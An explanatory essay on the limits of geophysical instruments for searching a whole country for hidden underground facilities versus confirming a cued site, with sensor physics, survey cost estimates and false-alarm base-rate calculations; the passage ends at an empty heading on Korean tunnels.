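# Searching a country for hidden underground facilities versus confirming a suspected site

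## What it takes to search an area and what it takes to confirm a site

Underground facilities are tunnels, bunkers, factories and storage halls that governments, armies and smugglers build to protect or hide what is inside. Military construction of these facilities spread after the 1991 Gulf War showed that precision-guided weapons could destroy almost any building on the surface. *Characterization of Underground Facilities* (Happer, Cornwall and colleagues, 1999) reports that by the end of that decade there were hundreds of such installations worldwide and many more under construction. JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, wrote the study for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

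Armies look for enemy weapons stores hidden underground, and border police look for smuggling tunnels. Arms inspectors check that a state has no undeclared facility, meaning one it failed to report as an agreement requires. Agreements to limit the development of artificial intelligence would need a similar check for data centers. Most instruments that sense what is underground have a range of tens or hundreds of meters, so their usefulness depends on how much the searchers know before they start.

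Wide-area search means looking for a facility of unknown position across a region or a whole country. In a country of 100,000 square kilometers, about the size of South Korea, searchers who know only that a hall may be dug into a hillside have to consider every hillside. If a satellite analyst notices a new road that stops at a rock face, the road is a cue, which is information from another source that searchers use to decide where to look. Testing whether there is a hall behind that rock face is point confirmation. Once a drill has broken through into the hall, working out its size, layout and purpose is characterization.

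A sensor with a range of 100 meters may well be enough to determine whether a suspected site contains an underground hall. To search the whole country with the same sensor, a crew would have to bring it within 100 meters of every point where a hall could be. The most important property of an instrument for wide-area search is therefore its standoff range, the greatest distance at which it can still detect its target.

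### What the instruments measure

Geophysical methods sense the subsurface through gravity, magnetic or electric fields, radar or ground vibration. They detect either a contrast between one material and the material around it or a disturbance that a machine sends into the ground. The National Academies' *Seeing into the Earth*, a US review of ways to study the ground without digging, distinguishes passive methods, which measure existing fields, from active ones, which put energy into the ground and record the response. Several methods can detect an air-filled cavity because it differs from rock in density, electrical properties and the speed at which it carries sound.

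Gravity instruments detect missing mass. Rock is denser than air, so gravity is slightly weaker directly above an empty tunnel than a short distance away. A gravimeter measures the strength of gravity, usually in milligals (one milligal is about a millionth of the Earth's gravity) or microgals, which are a thousand times smaller. A gravity gradiometer measures how quickly gravity changes from one point to another, in eötvös (E). One eötvös is a change of a billionth of a meter per second squared over one meter. The gradient is more sensitive to the edges of a mass. On a moving vehicle, the two sensors in a gradiometer shake together, so subtracting one reading from the other removes much of the error caused by the shaking. Shielding can't block gravity, but water in the cavity reduces the difference in density between the cavity and the surrounding rock, which weakens the signal.

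Magnetic instruments detect iron, which distorts the Earth's field, and electric current, which creates its own field. On land, natural variation in the rocks swamps the static distortion from iron, so Happer and colleagues thought it a poor way to look for facilities. Running machinery is a better target because pumps, fans and generators leak fields that alternate at the frequency of the power grid or of their own rotation. Active electromagnetic methods transmit low-frequency waves and look for the currents these induce in rails, pipes and cables, or for a pocket whose conductivity differs from its surroundings. How deep the waves go depends on the skin depth, roughly 500 × √(ρ/f) meters, where ρ is the resistivity of the ground in ohm-meters and f is the frequency in hertz. At 1,000 hertz, the skin depth is 500 meters in a resistive granite-like rock (1,000 ohm-meters) and under 90 meters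 in chalk (30 ohm-meters). In prospectors' experience the limit is tighter, and they can usually detect a tunnel or cave only out to about three times its diameter.

In passive seismic methods, geophones, small motion sensors in contact with the ground, can record vibrations such as the hum of a fan or the noise of a drill. With several geophones, an analyst can triangulate the source. In active methods, a crew sets off small explosions or runs a vibrating machine, then times the echoes. Cavity walls reflect sound because it travels far more slowly in air than in rock.

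Ground-penetrating radar sends pulses of 10 to 1,500 megahertz into the soil and records reflections from places where the electrical permittivity changes. Permittivity measures how strongly a material polarizes in an electric field, and is about 1 for air, under 10 for solid rock and about 80 for water. Radar gives the sharpest images of any surface method, but only at very shallow depths. ITRC's *Surface Geophysics*, a guide from a coalition of US state regulators, treats it as a tool for the top 100 feet (30 meters) or less, and for under 30 feet on most industrial sites, where clay absorbs the signal. In clean dry sand, a 100-megahertz antenna reaches 60 feet and a 1,000-megahertz antenna only 6. Radar can reach deeper in unweathered granite. At an underground laboratory in Manitoba, Canada, radar on the surface detected fracture zones as deep as 65 meters, and a borehole confirmed them.

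Resistivity surveys drive current into the ground through one pair of metal stakes and read the voltage across another pair. Air does not conduct, so a dry void appears as a patch of high resistance, while steel and wet clay appear as patches of low resistance. As a rough guide, the survey line must be a third longer than the depth the crew wants to reach, so a target 45 meters down needs a line of about 60 meters. Resolution drops quickly with depth, and ITRC advises distrusting any contractor who claims to resolve features a few meters across below the top 5 to 10 meters.

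All of these readings are ambiguous. A patch of high resistance may be a bunker, or it may be a false alarm caused by a natural cave or a lens of dry gravel. *Detection of Underground Structures and Tunnels*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory report by Mack, Moses and colleagues, calls the natural background "geologic clutter" and notes that no known radiation or particle passes through the earth and comes back with a signature unique to man-made structures. The report describes a test that the US Army sponsored in 1993 on a smuggling tunnel at Otay Mesa, California. The test compared six techniques: active and passive seismic, pulsed and continuous-wave electromagnetic, passive magnetic, and resistivity. The Army judged a continuous-wave electromagnetic system the best overall. One co-author of the report worked for the company that built that system. The testers already knew where the tunnel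 was, so they learned which instrument best confirms a tunnel but not how often any of them would find one in open country.

### The JASON scorecard

Happer and colleagues rated ten approaches by what they could reveal about a facility and from how far away.

| Method | What it can reveal | Standoff range | Outlook in 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagery and change detection | Adits, shape | Aircraft or satellite | Promising |
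| Spectroscopy | Effluents, nuclear material | Aircraft or satellite | Promising |
| Vibration sensing | Presence and location of machines | Laser: aircraft or satellite; geophones: up to 1 km | Promising |
| Passive electromagnetic | Location of machinery | About 1 km | Uncertain |
| Power-line monitoring | Current and voltage of machinery | About 100 m | Promising |
| Passive seismic imaging | Size, shape | About 100 m | Uncertain |
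| Active seismic imaging | Size, shape | About 100 m | Uncertain |
| Gravity gradiometer | Size, shape | About 100 m | Uncertain |
| Electromagnetic induction | Size, shape | None | Not promising |
| Chemical and biological sensors | Chemical or biological traces | None | Promising |

The methods that work from aircraft or satellites all depend on something at the surface, such as an entrance, a plume of gas or a vibrating vent. Methods that detect the cavity itself work from no more than about 100 meters away, and some cannot work from a distance at all.

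The scorecard is more optimistic than the study's text about two methods. It lists laser vibrometry, which measures a surface's vibration from reflected laser light, as usable from aircraft or satellites. But in daylight with turbulent air, the lasers of the time were 50 to 60 decibels noisier than a geophone, and the study group judged the ordinary version impractical against bare ground beyond a fraction of a kilometer. The optimistic rating rests on proposals from a manufacturer, Litton, and on targets such as exhaust stacks, which a well-hidden facility may not have. The one-kilometer range listed for passive electromagnetic sensing is also hoped for rather than demonstrated. A machine's magnetic field falls with at least the cube of distance, so moving ten times farther away weakens it a thousandfold or more. At one kilometer, natural noise from lightning and the upper atmosphere usually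 limits detection, and the group had yet to receive a figure for how strong a field a real facility leaks. They recommended measuring ordinary commercial machinery to get one.

Power lines may be detectable from much farther away than the 100 meters in the table, which is the range for a sensor near the line that measures how much power the machinery draws. The group heard of airborne magnetic sensors that could find the lines themselves from up to 40 kilometers away and to a depth of 100 meters below ground. If that range holds in practice, the sensors could search wide areas, but most of the power lines they found would lead to villages and factories.

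According to the study, a sensor must be within 20–60 meters of underground machinery in soil, or 200–600 meters in rock, to record its highest-frequency vibrations reliably. The machinery of interest vibrates at roughly 10 to 250 hertz. Waves travel at about 500 meters per second in soil and 5,000 in solid rock, so at 250 hertz one wavelength is 2 meters in soil and 20 meters in rock. Ground near the surface absorbs vibration at a rate that seismologists express as a quality factor, Q, where a low number means heavy losses. A wave that has traveled Q wavelengths keeps only about 4 percent of the amplitude it would have had in ground without losses. The study assumed a Q of 10 to 30, and its distances equal 10 to 30 wavelengths at 250 hertz.

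Lower frequencies travel farther but give less precise locations, because a sensor array can place a source only to within about one wavelength. At 10 hertz, a wavelength is 50 meters in soil and 500 meters in rock. Triangulation takes at least three sensors and works best when the source lies inside the ring they form, which is hard to arrange when nobody knows where the source is.

Louder sources are also easier to detect. The strongest source the group considered was a tunnel-boring machine running at about a megawatt, and geophones 50 meters above one recorded it clearly. Elevators, fans and machine tools in a finished facility are much quieter, so the best time to listen is during the digging.

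The study concluded that "most if not all techniques are really quite short-range" and were therefore unlikely to help in countries that refuse overflights and visits. Happer and colleagues put their hopes in small hidden sensors that an aircraft could drop beside a facility. These sensors can characterize a site that someone has already found. The study concentrated on characterization and discussed finding tunnels only in a short account of Korea, which credited defectors far more than instruments.

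### Gravity in numbers

The gravity calculation shows how quickly range runs out. Model a tunnel as a long empty cylinder of radius R whose center lies at depth Z in rock of density ρ, with the instrument at height h above the ground. G is the gravitational constant. Directly above the tunnel, the pull of gravity is weaker by

Δg = 2πGρR² / (Z + h)

and the gradient changes by

Γ = 2πGρR² / (Z + h)²

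The gravity signal and its gradient are both proportional to the tunnel's cross-sectional area, so halving the radius cuts them to a quarter. The gravity signal is inversely proportional to distance, and the gradient is inversely proportional to the square of distance.

The study's example is a tunnel with a radius of 5 meters, 45 meters deep in rock with a density of 2 grams per cubic centimeter. The instrument flies 100 meters above the ground, so the distance Z + h is 145 meters. The gravity signal is about 0.015 milligal, roughly one-seventieth of the one-milligal precision that moving gravimeters reached at the time. The gradient is almost exactly 1 E. Ship and aircraft gradiometers in the late 1990s had detection limits of 0.5 to 1 E, so the tunnel is just detectable.

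That example leaves no margin. At 200 meters up, the gradient drops to 0.35 E. In the same rock, a gradiometer with a limit of 1 E has to be within 29 tunnel radii of a tunnel's center to detect it, or 29 meters for a crawlway with a 1-meter radius. If the crawlway is 20 meters down, the instrument has to pass within 9 meters of the ground. At a satellite 200 kilometers up, the 5-meter tunnel would change the gradient by less than a millionth of an eötvös.

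The cylinder in the model is also infinitely long and sits in uniform rock. The gradient from a compact hall fades faster, with the cube of distance once the instrument is well away from it. Real ground also contains buried valleys and changes of rock type that shift the gradient. According to the study, drones carrying gradiometers could still become a powerful way to identify the presence and shape of a facility, though its table rated the method uncertain.

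### Whether range has grown since 1999

Field results from the past two years show better resolution and smaller, more mobile instruments. They show little gain in distance.

The clearest case is a May 2025 survey in Wuhan, described in *Detection of subsurface structures with a vehicle-based atom gravity gradiometer* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025). The team drove a quantum gradiometer into a small wood in a minivan. The instrument tosses two clouds of cold rubidium atoms upward, one above the other, and uses laser pulses to compare how strongly gravity accelerates each cloud. Measuring every 2 meters along a 16-meter line, the team found two dips in the gradient where a conventional gravimeter had shown only one broad anomaly. They suspected a civil air-defense tunnel, but when the building's managers let them in a week later, they found a basement room and a water reservoir under about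 half a meter of soil. They then modeled the gradient that the two chambers should produce and calculated from the survey readings that the water was 1.81 meters deep, compared with 1.85 meters when measured directly.

That is excellent characterization, but the team chose the wood because they had already seen an underground entrance there. Readings at the same points on two successive days differed by 14.6 E on average. By the formula above, the 5-meter tunnel produces a signal that large only within about 38 meters of its center. In the laboratory the instrument reached 0.49 E, but only after averaging for 7,000 seconds, almost two hours. In the field, a light wind rocked the van enough to interrupt measurements, and leveling the sensor took up to five minutes at some stops. Zhang and colleagues expect support legs and automatic leveling to fix much of this, which would bring the field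 figure closer to the laboratory one without changing how fast the signal fades.

Other quantum gravity results are shallower still. The Engineer's *Quantum gravity gradiometer makes first find outside lab* reports that a University of Birmingham team, working for the British defense ministry, found a tunnel one meter below the surface. Delta.g, a company that grew out of the university, offers the technology to road and rail engineers. According to the University of Birmingham's *Spin-out*, the company's chief claim is that it can survey 20 square meters in half a day, where digging takes up to two weeks. That is useful for a railway but too slow for searching a country.

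Gravimeters can now survey hundreds of kilometers while moving. *GNSS-free quantum gravity-aided navigation and fine-scale marine surveying* (2026) describes a 450-kilometer survey by road, at more than 500 times the speed of the closest earlier experiment with atoms on a moving ground vehicle. It also cites a separate shipboard instrument whose readings over 21 days differed from a satellite gravity map by −0.1 ± 2.2 milligals. Part of that scatter comes from the map, and it is small enough for navigation at sea. But the signal from the 5-meter tunnel at 145 meters is about 150 times smaller than the scatter.

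Magnetic sensing has perhaps advanced the most. War on the Rocks' *Quantum's Quietest Branch*, a commentary that urges military leaders to adopt quantum magnetometers, reports a year of demonstrations by the firm FieldLine Industries at a working mine. The firm's sensor array tracked an unmagnetized screwdriver carried through a tunnel under 20 meters of rock and detected a mining vehicle moving 152 meters away. Both results are impressive for objects that emit so little, but 152 meters is well inside the one kilometer that the 1999 scorecard lists for machinery, and the firm had set up its array over a mine it knew. The commentary recommends fixed arrays that watch a single site, such as a base or a stretch of border, and calls drones sweeping a city far from reality.

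Fiber-optic vibration sensing uses a glass cable as a row of thousands of sensors. Laser pulses travel down the fiber, a little light scatters back from every point along it, and ground motion that stretches the glass changes the returning light. A single cable can run for tens of kilometers, but soil absorbs vibration, which limits its reach to 20–60 meters on either side. At that reach, 50 kilometers of cable would cover a strip of only 2 to 6 square kilometers. A long, narrow strip suits a border, where searchers know which line the tunnel has to cross.

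Drones can carry some of these instruments over ground where a van cannot go. In a trial funded by the Australian defense department, a quantum sensor on a drone detected an underwater shipwreck, according to Australian Defence Magazine's *Quantum Sensor Detects Shipwreck in ASCA-Funded Demonstration* (2026). A wreck in water is a much easier target than a cavity in rock. Drones help mainly by flying low and fast, which shortens surveys, but the sensor must still pass close to the target.

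### Methods that do cover large areas

Satellite and aerial imagery is the main tool for searching whole regions. An analyst can spot tunnel entrances, heaps of excavated rock, new roads, power lines and ventilation openings, and can compare images from different dates to see what has changed. Happer and colleagues advised collecting baseline images as early as possible wherever underground work was likely, because a heap of rock is much stronger evidence of digging if an earlier image shows bare ground. Imagery fails when builders bring the rock out through an existing mine or put the entrance inside an ordinary building. Even when it shows an entrance, it seldom reveals what the facility is for.

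Radar satellites might also help find tunnel entrances. A pulse that travels down an adit and bounces back arrives late, so the entrance appears in the image as a smear in the wrong place. Happer and colleagues designed a filter to gather the smear into a bright spot at the right location. They tested it only in a computer simulation with a few targets, and named a trial on real radar data as the next step.

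Radar interferometry compares two radar images taken from nearly the same orbit and measures how far the ground moved between them, to within a fraction of the radar's wavelength. Digging a tunnel removes slightly more soil than the tunnel needs, and the ground above settles into the gap, leaving a shallow trough at the surface. At Willington Quay in England, a tunnel 4.25 meters wide and 13.4 meters down in clay lowered the surface by 2.2 centimeters after 23 days and by 8 centimeters after 504. A satellite radar with a 3-centimeter wavelength can detect movements of this size, and because the sinking continues for a year or more, the first image can be taken after the digging. The trough is typically five to ten times as wide as the tunnel, so in a case like this a searcher would look for a dip 20 to 40 meters across.

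The technique has worked best on a larger scale, as when researchers mapped ground movement from the 1992 Landers earthquake in California. It works for tunnels in soil, at depths of a few meters to a few tens of meters. A hall deep in solid rock may not move the surface measurably, and mining and groundwater pumping also make the ground sink.

Spectroscopy from above is a way to look for chemicals that a facility releases. One idea in the 1999 study was to search for fluorescence in the Fraunhofer lines, narrow gaps in the spectrum of sunlight where a glowing contaminant would stand out. By the study's estimate, a satellite 200 kilometers up with a one-meter telescope could collect enough light to detect contamination on a square meter of ground, assuming the contaminant lies in the open.

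Global seismic networks cover the largest area but detect the fewest kinds of event. They pick up earthquakes and underground explosions thousands of kilometers away because low-frequency waves lose little energy in deep rock. But a 1-hertz wave in solid rock is about 5 kilometers long, far too long to outline a tunnel or hall, and the higher frequencies that could do so die out within a few hundred meters of the source. A network can therefore detect a nuclear test in a tunnel on another continent, but not the tunnel's ventilation fans.

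## A worked estimate of a national underground survey

In principle, a crew can search any country by carrying a sensor with a 100-meter range past every hillside. This estimate assumes a country of 1,000,000 square kilometers, about the size of Egypt, whose government lets surveyors fly and walk wherever they like. The amount of work depends on how closely spaced the readings must be.

### Coverage, labor and cost

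An aircraft flying parallel lines 200 meters apart must fly 5 kilometers for each square kilometer, or 5 million kilometers for the whole country. At 60 meters per second (216 kilometers an hour), flying these lines takes about 23,000 hours.

The Irish Department of the Environment, Climate and Communications' *Contract award notice* (2023) records a price of €2.79 million before tax for about 120,000 kilometers of this kind of flying for Tellus, the program that maps Ireland's rocks and soils. At that rate, about €23 per kilometer, a survey of 5 million kilometers would cost €116 million. The department received only one bid and had expected to pay €4 million. At the rate it expected, the larger survey would cost €167 million.

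Weather and ferry flights lengthen the schedule. Geological Survey Ireland's *Tellus airborne geophysical contractor technical report 2016* (2016) reports that one Twin Otter flew 32,642 kilometers in 89 flights between 29 June and 31 October 2015. That is about 150 hours of flying along survey lines in 125 days. The distance includes control lines, which cross the main lines every 2 kilometers and add about a tenth to the total. According to Engineers Ireland's *Latest Tellus survey findings unearth building blocks of Ireland*, the season covered 5,810 square kilometers. At that rate, one aircraft would need 172 seasons to cover the larger country, and 20 aircraft would need almost nine.

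A network of vibration sensors 1 kilometer apart takes one sensor per square kilometer, or a million for the whole country. That spacing is too wide to pick up a machine's highest-frequency vibrations everywhere, because they fade within 200 to 600 meters in rock and a machine in the middle of a grid square is 707 meters from the nearest sensor. Happer and colleagues put the best spacing at less than 400 to 1,200 meters in rock and less than 40 to 120 meters in soil. At 120 meters, the country would need 69 million sensors.

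Digging is louder than a finished facility, so a sparser network might detect it. Ballard's *Tunnel Detection* (1982), a study for the US Army, proposed listening stations up to 5 miles (8 kilometers) apart, each with two sets of three to five geophones buried at different depths. Covering the country at that spacing would take about 15,000 stations. Ballard drew on a seismic network at the Loveridge coal mine in West Virginia, which located mining across 39 square kilometers to within 76 meters. But coal-cutting machinery makes much more noise than a small team with drills, and the Loveridge network also located crews laying a pipeline on the surface. Ballard recommended testing the proposed design where tunneling was about to start.

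A ground gravity survey would take the most labor. With stations 50 meters apart, it would need 400 per square kilometer, or 400 million for the country. At Medford Cave, a limestone cave in Florida where Ballard's colleagues tested their instruments, a gravity survey took about 30 hours of labor per 1,000 feet (305 meters) of line. The crew took most readings 10 feet apart, so each station took about 18 minutes. At that pace, the national survey would take 120 million hours, or 60,000 people working for a year. Analysis took another 20 hours per 1,000 feet in 1982, though modern software would shorten that.

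A 50-meter grid is also too coarse for small tunnels. It would detect the 5-meter-radius tunnel from the gravity example above, because the signal at the nearest station would be at least 36 microgals and the Florida survey was accurate to 3 to 6 microgals. But for tunnels 10 feet (3 meters) wide, Ballard recommended placing stations about 20 feet (6 meters) apart, which would require 27 billion stations to cover the country.

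Radar towed over the ground looks much quicker. Ballard calculated that two people towing an antenna at 2 miles an hour would need 0.2 hours of labor per 1,000 feet. The crew that surveyed Medford Cave needed 12 hours of labor to cover a little over 3,000 feet, or about 20 times as much per foot. The table uses both rates.

| Survey | Country of 1,000,000 km² | Site of 4 km² |
|---|---|---|
| Flight lines 200 m apart | 5 million km, 23,000 hours on the lines, €116–167 million | 20 km, under 6 minutes on the lines, €465–667 |
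| Vibration sensors 1 km apart | 1 million sensors | 4 sensors |
| Gravity stations 50 m apart | 400 million stations, 120 million hours of labor | 1,600 stations, 480 hours of labor |
| Ground radar lines 50 m apart | 20 million km, 13–260 million hours of labor | 80 km, 50–1,050 hours of labor |

The country is 250,000 times as large as a 4-square-kilometer site, so every figure in the right-hand column is smaller by that factor. Six people could finish the gravity survey of one site in two working weeks. Bringing the aircraft to the site would cost far more than flying it over the site.

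At that scale, a crew can also use methods that would be impractical for a whole country. In crosshole radar, the crew lowers a transmitter down one borehole and a receiver down another, and sends a pulse through the rock between them. Ballard advised drilling the holes no more than 100 feet (30 meters) apart and at least 50 feet deeper than the suspected tunnel. A row of holes across a site 2 kilometers wide would have 66 gaps. Surveying each gap takes about two hours of labor if the holes are 200 feet deep, so the radar work would take around 130 hours after the drilling.

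### National surveys that already exist

Governments have already flown geophysical surveys of whole countries, which is the best reason to doubt that a country is too big to search. *Ireland completes airborne geophysics survey*, published by Geological Survey Ireland in June 2026, reports that the Tellus survey has made its last flight after 16 years and more than 440,000 kilometers. The aircraft flew 60 meters above the ground along lines 200 meters apart. Flying that distance at €23 a kilometer would cost only about €10 million.

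The survey of Northern Ireland was quicker. Aircraft flew 82,000 kilometers of line over the whole territory in 2005 and 2006, at the same spacing and a height of 56 meters, according to the Geological Survey of Northern Ireland's *The Tellus airborne surveys of Northern Ireland*. An older survey of the whole United Kingdom covered 430,238 kilometers of line, according to *The geophysics of Northern Ireland*. Aircraft flew it in the late 1950s and early 1960s at about 1,000 feet (300 meters), with lines at least 2 kilometers apart.

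These surveys do not pick out caverns, partly because of what they measure. According to Geological Survey Ireland's *Airborne Survey FAQS*, the Tellus aircraft carries a magnetometer, a gamma-ray detector and an electromagnetic system. None of these measures gravity, so none responds to the mass missing from a cavern.

The magnetometer responds to magnetic minerals and iron. An empty cavity in limestone or granite barely changes the magnetic field, and the magnetic map of Medford Cave bore little relation to the known passages. A steel ladder and a sinkhole where people had dumped garbage distorted the map. A steel-lined hall close under a flight line might well show up, but so would barns, bridges and buried pipes.

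The gamma-ray detector measures natural radioactivity in shallow soil and rock, so it can map the risk of radon gas but cannot detect a hall 50 meters down. The electromagnetic system sends a weak signal from one wing to induce currents in the ground, and receives the signal at the other wing. Air carries no current, and dry granite carries very little, so replacing granite with air hardly changes the reading. Wet clay gives a stronger contrast, but each reading averages over a patch of ground much wider than a tunnel. *The RAFTA Project*, a study of the Irish data, set out to establish how much detail the system can resolve below the surface, which its abstract describes as "currently poorly understood."

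Line spacing also limits what a survey can detect. The 2015 season produced almost 30 million measurements, and the magnetic maps traced the join between two continents that collided 400 million years ago. A feature like that runs for many kilometers and crosses hundreds of flight lines, but a hall 100 meters long can lie entirely between two lines. Geological Survey Ireland treats the maps as a guide even for mining companies, because they can highlight areas worth a closer look but cannot by themselves locate a workable deposit.

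Suppose the same aircraft carried a gravity gradiometer and the 5-meter-radius tunnel lay 45 meters down, running midway between two flight lines. The aircraft would pass 100 meters to the side of the tunnel and 105 meters above it, so the distance would be 145 meters, as in the earlier example, and the signal would again be at most about 1 eötvös, which is barely detectable. A tunnel that crosses the flight lines would give about 1.9 eötvös directly below the aircraft. Over towns, where the Irish aircraft climbs to 240 meters, the signal from the same tunnel would fall to about a quarter of an eötvös.

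A more sensitive gradiometer and closer flight lines would help. Halving the line spacing to 100 meters would double the flying, but a national survey would still cost only a few hundred million euros, which a government with permission to fly could afford. However, a more sensitive instrument would also record more geologic clutter.

### False alarms and the base rate

Suppose engineers solve the range problem and build an airborne instrument that can check each square kilometer for a hidden hall. The country is divided into a million cells of 1 square kilometer, and exactly one holds a facility. The base rate, which is the share of searched places that hold a hidden facility, is then one in a million. The instrument has a 90 percent chance of raising an alarm over the facility and a 1 percent chance of raising a false alarm over any empty cell.

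The 999,999 empty cells produce 0.01 × 999,999, or about 10,000 false alarms. The facility produces 0.9 true alarms on average, and never more than one. The share of alarms that are right is

0.9 / (0.9 + 10,000) ≈ 0.00009

or about one in 11,000.

With a cue, such as an informant's description of a valley, analysts might judge that there is a 50 percent chance that the facility lies somewhere in a particular 100 cells. The same instrument then searches only those cells.

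- True alarms: 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 on average.
- False alarms: 0.01 × (100 − 0.5) ≈ 1.0 on average, since half a cell on average holds the facility.
- Share of alarms that are right: 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.995) ≈ 31 percent.

The instrument is no better than before. It raises fewer false alarms because it passes over fewer empty cells. For any search of N cells with a chance p that they contain the facility, a detection probability d and a false-alarm rate f,

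share of alarms that are right = dp / (dp + f(N − p)).

| Cells searched | Chance the facility is among them | Expected false alarms | Chance of finding it | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 10,000 | 90% | 0.009% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 10 | 72% | 7% |
| 100 | 50% | 1 | 45% | 31% |
| 4 | 50% | 0.035 | 45% | 93% |

The chance of finding the facility is dp, so it can never exceed p. With the 100-cell cue, it is 45 percent, and a perfect instrument would raise it only to 50 percent. Searchers can raise p by widening the area, as in the 1,000-cell row, but then they have to investigate more false alarms.

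If the crew checks every alarm in the 100 cells and finds nothing, the chance that the facility is there drops from 50 percent to 0.05 / 0.55, or 9 percent. The facility is then probably elsewhere in the country, and the searchers need a new cue more than a second search of the same cells.

The 1 percent false-alarm rate is an assumption, and a higher rate would make the results much less reliable. At 10 percent, the national survey would raise 100,000 false alarms, and only about 4 percent of alarms in the cued search would be right. For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million in the national survey and 0.45 percent in the cued search.

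One way to reduce the false alarms is to check every alarm with a second instrument. At the labor rate from Medford Cave, a ground gravity survey of 10,000 cells would take 1.2 million hours, or 600 people working for a year. This is a hundredth of the labor needed to survey the whole country, and a determined government could pay for it. If the second instrument had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, 100 false alarms and 0.81 true ones would remain on average. A third such instrument would leave one false alarm and 0.73 true ones.

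But the errors aren't independent. A natural cave differs from solid rock in the same ways as a bunker does, so it causes false alarms in the gravity, resistivity and seismic surveys together. At Medford Cave, anomalies in the gravity, radar and seismic data coincided at several places outside the mapped passages. Drillers tested three of these places and found natural cavities, one filled with clay. Ballard could count these as successes because the aim was to detect cavities, but in a search for bunkers all three would have been false alarms that had passed more than one test. In limestone country, searchers would have to drill or walk in to settle many of the alarms, and would need permission at thousands of places.

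### Trials over known cavities

Most published tests of these instruments take place over cavities that are already mapped. In the Florida study, which is among the most thorough, the US Army's Waterways Experiment Station and its contractors tried about 28 techniques in 1979 and 1980. Ballard's report concentrates on two sites. The known passages at Medford Cave are air-filled, with roofs 10 to 22 feet (3 to 7 meters) below the surface. At Manatee Springs, cave divers had mapped water-filled passages about 100 feet (30 meters) down.

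Several methods did well at detecting cavities. At Medford Cave, seismic refraction, which times sound waves that travel along the top of a hard layer, gave late arrivals or very poor signals on six of the seven lines that crossed known cavities. At Manatee Springs, gravity readings were about 20 microgals below the site's reference level over the main channel and 20 to 40 above it elsewhere. Ten of the 12 boreholes there agreed with the gravity map. Crosshole radar showed a clear change at the top of the deep channel.

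Other methods did badly. Seismic reflection results did not match the known caves at all. In another seismic test, the crew set out detectors in an arc around an explosive charge. Some detectors directly above cavities recorded no delay in the shock wave's arrival, while others recorded long delays where nobody had mapped a cave. Thicker soil may have caused those delays.

Knowing where the caves were helped the radar operators, and searchers in open country would not have that knowledge. One contractor's radar returned characteristic echoes on every line over a mapped void except one. On that line the cave roof was about 16 feet (5 meters) down, and the echoes were so weak that the operators would probably have missed them if they had not known about the cave. Another contractor got no echo from a cave roof 22 feet (7 meters) down, under 7 feet of clay, even with aluminum foil stuck to it.

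In March 1995, ground above an abandoned coal mine in Ohio collapsed, damaging several vehicles and closing an interstate highway for months. This gave the state's highway engineers a reason to look for voids. In *Detection of Underground Voids in Ohio by Use of Geophysical Methods*, Munk and Sheets (1997) used radar to survey three stretches of highway, all chosen because the ground had subsided there or nearby. The radar easily detected every void in their computer models, but the models left out clutter.

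On Interstate 470, the radar reached less than 15 feet (4.6 meters) down, while the mined coal seam lay anywhere from the surface to 40 feet down. It showed no void directly, though some disturbed patches may have been collapsed ground above one. On Interstate 70, the mine was about 50 feet (15 meters) down and the radar reached less than 5 feet. The strongest echoes came from an overhead power line, a guardrail and the survey vehicle, and the antenna could not distinguish objects above the ground from objects below it. On State Route 33, where the bedrock is limestone, the radar reached more than 50 feet and recorded rock layers and possible solution features. The method thus ranged from useful to nearly useless at sites where the crew already had good reason to expect a void.

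A trial over a known cavity measures d in the formula above, the chance of an alarm when there is something to find. It gives hardly any information about f, the false-alarm rate. To measure f, a crew would have to survey ordinary ground, chosen without regard to what lies beneath, and then drill both where the instrument raised an alarm and where it did not. The grid at Medford Cave covered less than a hectare of ground full of holes. Ballard's table of surface methods lists the labor, training and depth for each, with 90 percent confidence of detecting a 10-foot tunnel at depths of 9 to 75 feet, but it does not include false-alarm rates.

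A crew that knows the passage's position can also choose an antenna that suits the depth, run the lines across it rather than along it, and repeat a doubtful reading. Natural caves are also easier to detect than tunnels. Ballard noted that the processes that form a cave disturb a much larger volume of rock than the cave itself, whereas a tunnel affects rock only within about two diameters of its center line. So a detection rate from a cave will probably be too high for a tunnel of the same size.

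Ballard's report also covers tests in which the searchers did not know the position of the source. In 12 field exercises, people playing trapped miners pounded on a mine ceiling. The error was less than 50 feet (15 meters) in four exercises, less than 100 feet in another six and about 150 feet in the remaining two. In a similar demonstration at a coal mine in Kentucky, a crew about 600 feet (180 meters) underground pounded on a roof bolt at a place of their own choosing. Within 15 minutes, a team at the surface had located them to within 80 feet (24 meters), and a later correction for the speed of sound in the overlying ground cut the error to 50 feet. The demonstration was a fair test of how well geophones locate a source, but the team already knew that someone was pounding somewhere below an array about 2,000 feet long and 1,200 feet wide, an area of roughly a fifth of a square kilometer.

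The report also describes one search outside test sites, in which another Army research command used an automated resistivity system to look for tunnels. The search detected a tunnel the Army already knew about and found no new ones.

### Which limit binds first

A state that wants to hide a facility can refuse overflight, and the survey's other limits matter only if it doesn't. The Irish aircraft fly at heights that the aviation authority approves, and from the ground they sound like a passing truck. They don't fly in rain, wind or cloud. A survey like this takes years of open flying, and no government can run one in secret over another country.

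If the host agrees, sensor range is the next obstacle. The flying is affordable at €116 to €167 million, but no instrument now on the Irish aircraft can detect a cavern, and a gravity gradiometer flown at the same height would be at the edge of its sensitivity. Crews can make up for short range by walking, but even a fairly coarse gravity grid would take a prohibitive 60,000 years of labor. The labor is so great because the range is short, and an instrument that could detect a hall from a kilometer away would need far fewer passes.

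Even such an instrument would produce false alarms. At a 1 percent rate, somebody would have to visit 10,000 places, and a host country that had allowed aircraft might not allow drilling at that many.

A cue eases most of these limits together. Narrowing the search from a million cells to 100 cuts the labor by a factor of 10,000 and the expected false alarms from 10,000 to one. A crew with only 100 square kilometers to cover can carry the sensor close to the ground, though its range stays the same. The request to the host also covers one valley instead of the whole country. But the chance of finding the facility can't exceed the chance that the cue is right, so the quality of the cue matters more than the quality of the sensor. In the 100-cell example, where the cue has a 50 percent chance of being right, replacing the 90 percent sensor with a perfect one raises the chance of finding the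 facility from 45 to 50 percent. Keeping the 90 percent sensor but using a cue with an 80 percent chance of being right about the same 100 cells raises it to 72 percent.

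## Tunnels under the Korean Demilitarized Zone

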